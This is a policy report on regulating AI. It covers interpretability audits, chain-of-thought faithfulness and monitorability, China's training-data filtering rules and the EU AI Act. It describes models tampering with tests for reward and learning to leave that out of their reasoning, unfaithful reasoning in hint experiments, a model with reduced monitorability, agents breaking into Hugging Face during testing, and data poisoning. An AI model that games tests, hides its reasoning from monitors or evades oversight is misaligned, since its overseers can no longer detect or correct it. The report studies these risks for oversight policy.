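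Whether these methods are useful is a separate question. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge them by the decisions they make possible, and compare them with simpler alternatives. On one benchmark, instructing or fine-tuning a model often controlled its behaviour better than adjusting its internals did. The paper lists some practical uses, including Anthropic's examination of activations in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but says they are a fairly small part of the literature. This paper and the review by Barez and colleagues are not independent assessments, because they share three authors.

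### Why finding nothing proves little

Orgad and colleagues call the problem of verifying that a model lacks dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even when outsiders have its parameters. Poems illustrate the difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote the next line. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, says the model picks the last word and then works out a sentence that leads to it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or had planned using something their features did not capture.

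A search for a hidden aim has the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues write that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit would detect such an aim a quarter of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the suspicion falls to

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7 per cent

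With an audit that detected 95 per cent of hidden aims, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Nobody has established a detection rate for hidden aims in the most capable models, so a regulator cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Full reverse engineering doesn't remove the doubt either. Barez and colleagues describe how three teams studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first team explained the algorithm the networks had learned, the second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and the third found both incomplete. The networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model and did one well-defined task.

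### Two legal standards

A statute might require developers to "use interpretability and report the results". A developer with a few specialists could comply today, since it has the access to its own model that most methods require. But it could also comply by merely running one probe on a hundred prompts and reporting that it found no deception.

Barez and colleagues recommend stating how much of the model the researchers examined. Researchers would write that "no deception circuit was found" among, say, the top 10 per cent of links by influence, instead of "no deception circuit exists". A useful reporting rule would require this wording, the number of prompts tried and the share of prompts the method did not satisfactorily explain. It would also require a detection rate, which is much harder to supply. A regulator could measure it by having a separate team plant hidden aims in copies of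 a model and asking the auditors to find them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 95 per cent of such aims, the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59. Even a high score would leave some doubt, because aims that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

A stricter statute might require developers to "prove the model has no hidden aim", which no developer can now do for a capable model. If regulators enforced this literally, they would in effect ban the release of such models. Some campaigners might welcome a ban, but legislators should then debate it openly. If regulators instead accepted a clean audit as proof, they would be certifying models on evidence that Lindsey and colleagues consider weak.

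A claim about one decision is easier to test. To check whether ethnicity influenced a loan refusal, an investigator could suppress the model's internal representation of ethnicity and see whether the decision changed. A change would suggest that it did. Orgad and colleagues cite work suggesting that similar interventions may reveal medical models that rely too much on patients' demographic details. If the loan decision doesn't change, the model may still have used another representation of the same information, such as the applicant's address. An investigator should also alter the application itself, which is a simpler check.

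On this evidence, Anthropic does not look close to Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting most problems in a model. The one-in-four figure comes from 2025 and from a method whose inventors expected better ones to replace it, so it may understate what Anthropic can do now. The Jacobian lens is one sign of progress. But the 2026 reviews still describe incomplete explanations, poor scaling and a lack of agreed tests, and little more than a year remains. Anthropic might meet a looser version of the goal by combining probes, graphs and behavioural tests to catch most known types of problem, but outsiders could not verify this without a measured detection rate.

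### Would a mandate speed the science?

The first argument for a mandate is about incentives. Orgad and colleagues say researchers can publish a new method without showing that it helps anyone, while their peers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". A legal duty could create demand for methods that work. It could also let more people test those methods if it gave outside auditors access to the parameters of commercial models. Barez and colleagues cite an argument that relying only on behavioural tests discourages developers from learning how failures arise.

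Opponents can point to the same weak standards. If the law counted reports, companies would have reason to choose easy questions and methods that rarely find anything. Readers might then mistake a long technical report for evidence of safety. Specialists would spend time on compliance instead of research or safeguards that work sooner, and Barez and colleagues warn that heavy investment in interpretability can take effort away from such work. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, without requiring full transparency except for high-stakes uses. Publishing details of a model's safeguards could also help attackers avoid them.

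A law that required a specific method would become outdated. If a legislature had required attribution graphs in the spring of 2025, it would have committed developers to a technique that Lindsey and colleagues already called a stepping stone.

These sources describe no case in which a legislature imposed such a mandate and researchers measured the result, so neither side has direct evidence. The objection about empty reports is persuasive against a bare duty to publish, but much weaker against a duty to take part in blind tests with planted faults, because a company that chose a useless method would get a low score. Such tests would also give researchers the clear measure of success that Orgad and colleagues say the field lacks. A legislature could start by funding tests on open-weight models, which would need no company's permission. It could then make the tests compulsory for commercial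 developers once auditors had shown that they could find most of the planted faults.

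## Reading a model's written reasoning: faithfulness and the risk of a badly drafted rule

A model's chain of thought is much quicker to inspect than its activations. A specialist can take an hour or two to interpret an attribution graph, while a second language model can read a chain of thought in seconds and flag any mention of cheating or sabotage. But the chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer, and a badly drafted law could push developers to train models in ways that make it even less informative.

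### Slipping hints into exam questions

Researchers understand too little of a model's computation to compare it directly with the chain of thought, so they look for behaviour that contradicts the text. One common test asks the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint towards a wrong answer the second time. Suppose a model first answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to C after the researchers add that a Stanford professor favours C. If the chain of thought cites the professor, it is faithful on this point. If it gives only a chemical argument for C, it is not. The faithfulness rate is

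(switched answers where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

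Young repeated the test on 12 newer or updated reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with model size. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on the grading method. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

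| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

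A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then presents C as an independent conclusion could pass the word search but fail the stricter test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints and looser marking, and perhaps to changes in the model. The higher scores are therefore not good evidence that newer models are more faithful.

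A rougher word count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A short answer normally leaves out most of the working, so Young goes too far in concluding that models suppress the information. An inspector who read only the answers would still miss many of the acknowledgements.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it may say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

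### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor that reads chains of thought can be useful even if the text does not report everything. They are interested in monitorability, the degree to which a reader can detect misbehaviour. The paper has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

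Part of their argument concerns the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. While it computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model can continue it only by writing a token and reading that token back in at the first layer. So on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Models also tend to write in ordinary language because they learned from it in pretraining.

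On easier tasks, a model may write down its reasoning out of habit. Researchers have already caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring. But this habit is less dependable than a need to write the reasoning down, and Korbak and colleagues point out that most faithfulness tests use simple questions, which can't show whether a model is writing from habit or need. A model that leaves a professor's hint out of a one-step answer might still have to write out a plan for a complicated cyberattack, though some harmful actions need very little planning.

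The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how useful this kind of monitoring could be. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own assessment of a monitor it had not switched on.

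Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. They accept that a developer might reasonably allow a small loss of monitorability to use a training method that made the model much better behaved.

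### How a penalty can teach silence

Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests. It can solve the task honestly 30 per cent of the time, or pass every time by tampering with the tests. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, and tampering earns 1.

The developer reads some chains of thought, finds the model discussing tampering and starts deducting half a point whenever the text mentions it. A model that tampers openly now earns 0.5 points, still more than it would for honest work, while one that tampers without mentioning it earns the full point. Doubling the deduction cuts the reward for open tampering to zero but doesn't change the reward for silent tampering. The model can therefore learn not to mention tampering without ever having planned to deceive anyone. The developer then sees reasoning that no longer mentions tampering and loses the evidence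 that would have exposed it.

Penalizing the tampering itself would work better, provided the developer could detect the tampering without relying on the text. The problem arises when developers use the same text as both evidence and a training target. Davies and Bearman draw the same lesson from OpenAI research published in 2025.

Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues note that the same parameters usually produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Human raters who can see the reasoning may mark down an answer because of it. Even a penalty for length could lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs.

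Developers can also grade reasoning by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed the chains of thought of some recent models to automated graders during reinforcement learning, and argued that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring about this mistake, but the incident shows that a company can break its own rule without noticing.

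### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how well a second model, the monitor, could infer what Astra had done from its chain of thought, its actions or both. The monitor's score depends on both catching misbehaviour and leaving innocent cases alone, so flagging everything does not help.

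Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. OpenAI found that much, but not all, of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared when it compared chains of similar length. In one health test, the experimenters' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change. The hint experiments measure the same fault. Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

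OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra's result makes the title of an earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, look dated. A model that can shape its reasoning on request will not necessarily mislead anyone, but a monitor has less reason to trust the text.

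Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured tasks by how long they take a person, and estimated that GPT-5.5, answering immediately, would fail half the time on tasks of just over three minutes. Gould and Ward expected leading models to pass 25 minutes by about 2030, with wide uncertainty. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra may have brought a tenfold increase. From a baseline of three minutes, that would put Astra at about half an hour, roughly four years ahead of the forecast. The two sets of tests may not be comparable, but an increase anywhere near that size weakens the argument that dangerous plans must appear in a model's written reasoning.

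OpenAI has not found the cause. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place, which is a weaker claim than saying graders never see it. It also says changes to the model's architecture do not explain the increased control. The model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to work without that reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a law that prohibited only direct grading would not have prevented the decline.

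OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model followed security restrictions better than Sol. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal and says auditors need other methods as well.

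Other developers report milder problems. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible, and that Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in the more powerful models.

A regulator could ask for evidence before training as well as before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August OpenAI temporarily held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. A law could make this mandatory by requiring a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the developer would have to argue in advance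 that its monitors would catch serious misbehaviour, and say how far monitorability could fall before it stopped the run. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, and a regulator would need to know that limit.

### Draft one: the reasoning must be acceptable

A legislature alarmed by a chain of thought that discussed sabotage might write, "A model's reasoning shall not be deceptive, discriminatory or harmful." Developers could comply most easily by penalising such text in training, which is the mistake in the tampering example.

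If a bank uses a general model to process loans, and the model writes that an applicant's address suggests her ethnicity and then rejects her, the bank has evidence of unlawful discrimination. Under this rule, the sentence itself would be an offence. The developer might train the model to stop writing it, and the model could still use the address. A better rule would punish the discrimination and treat the chain of thought as evidence of it.

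### Draft two: users must see the reasoning

Giving users the full chain of thought is more attractive because they could spot errors and report misconduct, and the refused applicant would learn more than the final answer told her. Korbak and colleagues still decline to recommend it. If customers, journalists and opponents in court can read every chain of thought, the developer has a strong reason to make it look harmless, and training the model is the obvious way to do so.

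Developers also object to publication because competitors could train their own models on the text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer omits. The applicant might also mistake a plausible chain of thought for a full account of the decision, which Young's results suggest it often would not be. A separate duty to give reasons would serve her better, and the bank could meet it without publishing the chain of thought.

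Davies and Bearman would instead give access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Some developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, but such access currently depends on the company. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could read Astra's reasoning for two days of a three-day test. It had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A statutory right of access would prevent such gaps and put less pressure on developers to tidy the text than publication would.

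### Draft three: measure, report and leave the text alone

A third clause might read, "The developer shall measure and report the monitorability of each frontier model, and shall not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable." This clause fits the evidence better than the other two.

The proposal by Davies and Bearman covers the first half. They ask developers to report five things:

- whether outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's architecture
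- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model scores on several kinds of faithfulness test
- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone

They found in their audit that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully reported the last item and only partly reported the other four. Some of the measurements take little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a standard prompt that any capable language model can use to grade how legible and complete a chain of thought is.

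The proposal is a recommendation to developers, not a bill, and it does not ban training against the text. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders often cannot verify what pressure training put on the reasoning. They also describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that comes closer to the whole clause. It would subject training methods to more scrutiny and require a developer that moved away from written reasoning to show that monitorability had not declined. Shah and Dragan mention regulation as one possible way to preserve transparent architectures. The EU's code of practice also mentions reasoning traces.

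The ban would need careful wording. If it covered only rewards for what the text says, developers could still penalise length, even though short chains of thought account for most of Astra's decline. A ban on every indirect influence might outlaw ordinary training on final answers. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone could rule out training methods that turn out to make models safer. A workable version might prohibit rewards calculated from the chain of thought, except in documented experiments. It would also require developers to record what each grader could see, so that an inspector could check, and to report accidental exposure.

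Developers reporting their own results could choose a flattering test. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9 per cent with one marking method and 68.3 per cent with the other, on the same responses. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test open so that developers can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to train for a known benchmark, but this makes companies harder to compare. A regulator could have an outside evaluator run one common test with secret questions, alongside whatever the developer chose to publish. It should be wary of setting a pass mark, since companies would be tempted to train for it.

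A duty to report would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra, because OpenAI did report the decline. Lawmakers who want more than a warning would have to decide what a developer must do after a bad result. They could require the developer to justify the release in a safety case, or to rely on monitors that do not need the chain of thought and that outsiders have already tested.

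## China's rules on training data

China is the clearest example of a state that requires developers to filter training data. Its rules specify how much bad material disqualifies a website as a source, how many forbidden keywords a developer should list and how many documents people must check by hand. The same rules require developers to keep out calls to overthrow the government, pirated books and personal information collected without consent.

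### From the 2023 measures to a national standard

The legal basis for China's rules on training data is Article 7 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which covers both pretraining and post-training. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent to use personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

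Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the Core Socialist Values (the Communist Party's official statement of national values) and to keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 7 does not order anyone to delete political material from training data, so a developer could in principle have trained on such content and then stopped the model from repeating it.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied the content rules to training data as well, and its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set the numerical limits. A national standard of the same title from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) kept most of these limits and took effect in November 2025. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than mandatory, but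 it supports the filing that the Interim Measures require of services able to shape public opinion.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore test a very capable model internally without meeting the data rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them, so an exemption like this would leave out some of the systems that worry safety researchers most.

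### Politics, property and safety in one list

Both versions of the standard list 31 risks. The first 29 define "illegal and unhealthy information", which developers must filter out of training data.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health |
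| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services (not used to filter data) | 2 | Medical answers that contradict common scientific knowledge |

Most of the political controls are in the first group, which also covers material that many democracies restrict. The group includes "false and harmful information" and anything else that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, so officials can lengthen the list without amending the standard. TC260 also barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. This tied training data to the Great Firewall, which Skladany cites as proof that datarails could work. The data clauses of the 2025 standard do not repeat the ban, though the list of 29 risks would still exclude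 much of the same material.

The rules on lawful sourcing are hard to satisfy in full. Mondaq's *Exploring Compliance Pathways For Intellectual Property In Large Model Training Data* explains that Chinese copyright law lists 13 situations in which someone may use a work without permission or payment, none of which easily covers model training. A cautious developer would need licences for most of the copyrighted pages in a web crawl.

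The rules cover dangerous capabilities and misalignment much less. None of the 29 risks mentions biological weapons or text that might teach a model to deceive, although a regulator could treat some such material as promoting terrorism. The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological and chemical weapons, but set no filter or test for this. The data and model clauses of the 2025 standard omit this warning, but require developers to check models regularly for backdoors. China therefore asks for extensive filtering but does not specifically require the removal of dangerous biology, which is the kind of filtering with the best experimental support.

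The standard defines training data as all data used directly as input for training, including post-training. This definition would cover the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned. But a filter for the 29 risks would probably not have removed them, because insecure code is neither subversive nor discriminatory.

### How a website gets into the data

Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect any of it. After collection, the developer must sample the source again, and the same limit determines whether the data may be used. A forum with a million pages would fail if 60,000 of them were illegal or unhealthy, and the developer could not use the other 940,000. If only 40,000 were illegal or unhealthy, the forum would pass and the developer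 could filter those pages out.

A "source" can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. A website that would fail by itself might therefore pass as a small part of a large dataset.

The developer then has to filter all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500 terms, and the developer chooses the rest. The developer should update the library every week. The classifiers must cover all 31 risks.

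To check the result, people examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software then tests at least 10 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The 2024 document told developers to filter out "all" illegal and unhealthy information, yet a dataset could pass the manual check with 160 bad items among the 4,000. A 2 per cent failure rate across a collection the size of Olmo 3's, which has 9.7 billion documents, would amount to 194 million documents.

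The assessment method also allows the developer to run the software test with the same keywords and classifiers it used to filter the data. If the filter missed a coded reference to a banned subject, a test using the same tools would miss it too and count the document as acceptable. The manual sample is a more independent check, but it is tiny compared with the dataset.

The standard also sets no limit on how much harmless text a developer may delete. It does limit refusals by the finished model, which may decline no more than 5 per cent of the test questions it should answer. Without a similar limit on filtering, a cautious company has a strong incentive to remove ambiguous documents.

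The test for personal information is stricter than the test for subversive content. Assessors check at least 4,000 random items, and the data fails if even one item contains personal information without consent or another legal ground for using it.

### Who certifies compliance

TC260 let companies assess themselves or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. A company that failed a requirement could show that another method worked equally well, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later, and the report would conclude that it had partially met the requirements.

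The company submits the report when it files its service with the regulator. Under the Interim Measures, inspectors can require a company to explain its data sources and labelling rules, but must keep its trade secrets confidential. The public learns much less. The 2024 document recommended that developers publish a summary of the copyrighted parts of their data, but the intellectual-property clause in the 2025 standard drops it.

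A companion standard deals specifically with training data. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, is available in an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found its full text in public when it published the translation.

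### What a sample of 4,000 can find

If a share *p* of the items in a dataset is bad, a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one bad item with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^4000

| Bad items in the dataset | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Average number in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 250 in 100 million | 1% | 0.01 |

The manual check gives a good estimate of the share of bad material when that share is large. A dataset with 3 per cent bad material would almost always pass the 96 per cent test, and one with 5 per cent would almost always fail. The check also takes little labour, since one person spending 30 seconds on each document could read 4,000 in about 33 hours.

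Sampling is a poor way to find rare documents, and as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a fault in a model. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of those 250 from a dataset of 100 million, an inspector would need a sample of about 1.2 million documents, which would take 10,000 hours to read. The software check, which samples 10 per cent of the dataset, would cover about 25 of them, but it would have to recognise innocent-looking documents as attacks. Even if it recognised all 25, the dataset would pass, because 25 bad items in 10 million is far below the 2 per cent limit.

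A dataset with a perfect inspection result could still do harm. If all 4,000 sampled items are clean, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.075 per cent of the dataset is bad. In a dataset of 100 million documents, that allows for almost 75,000 bad ones.

A regulator who relies on sampling should use it to enforce a maximum share, and use other methods for material that is dangerous in small amounts. An inspector looking for hazardous biology could sample only the biology documents. If 10,000 hazardous documents sat among a million on biology, a sample of 4,000 from that million would contain about 40 of them, compared with an average of 0.4 in a sample of the same size from the full 100 million. This would not work for planted documents, which could be about anything. For those, the 2025 standard has backdoor checks and records of where data came from, although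 a record showing that a page came from a respectable website would not show whether someone had edited it.

### Tracing a refusal to its cause

A Chinese chatbot may refuse to discuss the 1989 crackdown because its developer removed accounts of it from the pretraining data, but other measures in the standard could also produce the refusal. The standard encourages developers to fine-tune models on safety examples and requires them to screen what users type. For models that run on a user's own device, it also requires checks on the output.

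To pass the tests, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions designed to draw out forbidden content, but no more than 5 per cent of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". In a separate content test, at least 90 per cent of its output must be free of all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. A model that refused all political questions would fail, so developers have to make it give answers that officials would accept. Readers may find a slanted answer harder to notice than a refusal.

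A count of refusals in a company's app is therefore weak evidence of what was in the model's pretraining data. If the model is open-weight, a researcher could ask the same questions without the company's input and output filters. The researcher could also test the version from before post-training, if the developer had released it. Brief retraining is another test, because O'Brien and colleagues found that it undid safeguards added after pretraining much more easily than the effects of filtering the pretraining data. If retraining on a few hundred examples about other subjects restored a detailed account of 1989, the model had probably learned about it in pretraining and been taught to withhold it. If the account did not return, filtered pretraining data would be a more likely explanation, though the model might be too small to remember the details.

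### New rules and inspections in 2026

In July 2026 China brought in rules for AI companions and other services that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional contact. Article 11 requires training data to conform to socialist core values (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026, full Japanese translation titled *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*). Article 7 of the 2023 measures had left this requirement to the standards, but it is now in a binding regulation. Developers must also guard against data poisoning and assess the safety of synthetic data. Experiments have demonstrated the risks that both duties address, but the article gives no test or threshold for either duty.

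The draft also required datasets to reflect "fine traditional Chinese culture", according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* questioned how a company could put the requirements on values and culture into practice. The final text keeps the requirement on values but drops the one on traditional culture.

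The same regulation addresses the manipulation that worries Skladany without banning research on human weaknesses. It prohibits services from flattering users into emotional dependence or psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm them. These prohibitions are closer to Hartzog's duty of loyalty than to datarails.

Providers must assess a new service, including how they handled training data, before launch and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports every year and can inspect a company that has failed to carry out its assessment properly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that work assistants and customer-service bots are exempt if they do not provide ongoing emotional interaction. The highest fine in the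 regulation is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company, which would lose far more if it were ordered to stop providing the service.

Regulators have also begun to examine training data in their enforcement campaigns. Mondaq's legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that a 2025 campaign looked at how companies managed their training text, but the penalties it describes mostly concerned harmful output and failure to file. In April 2026 the regulator began a new four-month campaign that included the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

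### A workable procedure and a dangerous list

China's experience suggests that some developers could operate under a filtering law. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the 2025 standard, and Mondaq describes Chinese models that year as close to or level with the world's best on some measures. The procedure also uses ordinary tools that a medium-sized developer could afford.

This is weaker evidence that developers filter as thoroughly as the rules demand. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. Companies mostly test their own models, and a regulator who punishes bad output gives them more reason to fix the output than the data. The success of Chinese models also doesn't show that filtering doesn't harm performance. Measuring its effect would require training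 the same model with and without the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

Filtering training data can also be politically dangerous. If a factory exploded and officials called reports of the death toll "false and harmful information", developers could add the factory's name to their keyword libraries within a week, and the next models they pretrained might have no account of the disaster. Users would not know what was missing, and journalists whose articles had been removed would have no obvious way to object. Filtering is attractive for virology because its effects last, but for the same reason the history would be hard to restore.

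A legislature that borrowed the procedure could name a few scientific subjects in the statute and require a public vote to add another. It could also publish the test for each subject, limit how much harmless text developers may delete and let authors challenge the list. Skladany's plan has none of these limits. In the United States, even a short list would face First Amendment objections.

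## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

In 2023 the European Union came close to writing requirements for both curated training data and interpretable AI reasoning into law. The final AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains narrower versions of both. Developers of general-purpose models must describe their training data, but the Act sets no standard for filtering it. The Act also entitles people to reasons for some decisions, though it does not require anyone to trace a model's computation. A voluntary code of practice adds detail for the most capable models.

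### What Parliament asked for in 2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and organised it around uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for "foundation models", its name for large general models. A developer could use only datasets that had gone through data governance measures, including checks for bias and for unsuitable sources. It would also have to design the model for "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". (A corrigible model is one that people can correct.)

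This wording was vague. Parliament did not say what made a source unsuitable, and no developer could have shown what level of interpretability was appropriate for a large model. But the duty would have been binding, and regulators could have made it more precise as the science improved.

Parliament had to agree the final text with the member states' governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers.

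The argument for regulating how AI is used works well for a tool that assesses loan applications, because the law can regulate the bank that uses it. But it works badly for an open-weight model that can give instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, because the person who misuses the model may be anonymous and outside the EU.

The compromise of December 2023 gave every developer of a general model some binding duties, mostly to produce documents. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also had to manage risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The compromise dropped the general duties on data governance and interpretability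 that Parliament had proposed.

### Data quality in high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules on training data apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for judging creditworthiness and choosing job applicants. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the datasets used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.

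Article 10 could improve systems like the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, because a regulator could compare the families in the tool's training data with the population it was meant to assess. It does much less about dangerous knowledge or misalignment. It does not list forbidden subjects, and a page about nerve agents is not an error or a bias of the kind that matters for a loan decision.

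A developer testing a loan tool for ethnic bias may need to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Amendments adopted in July 2026 give developers more freedom to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

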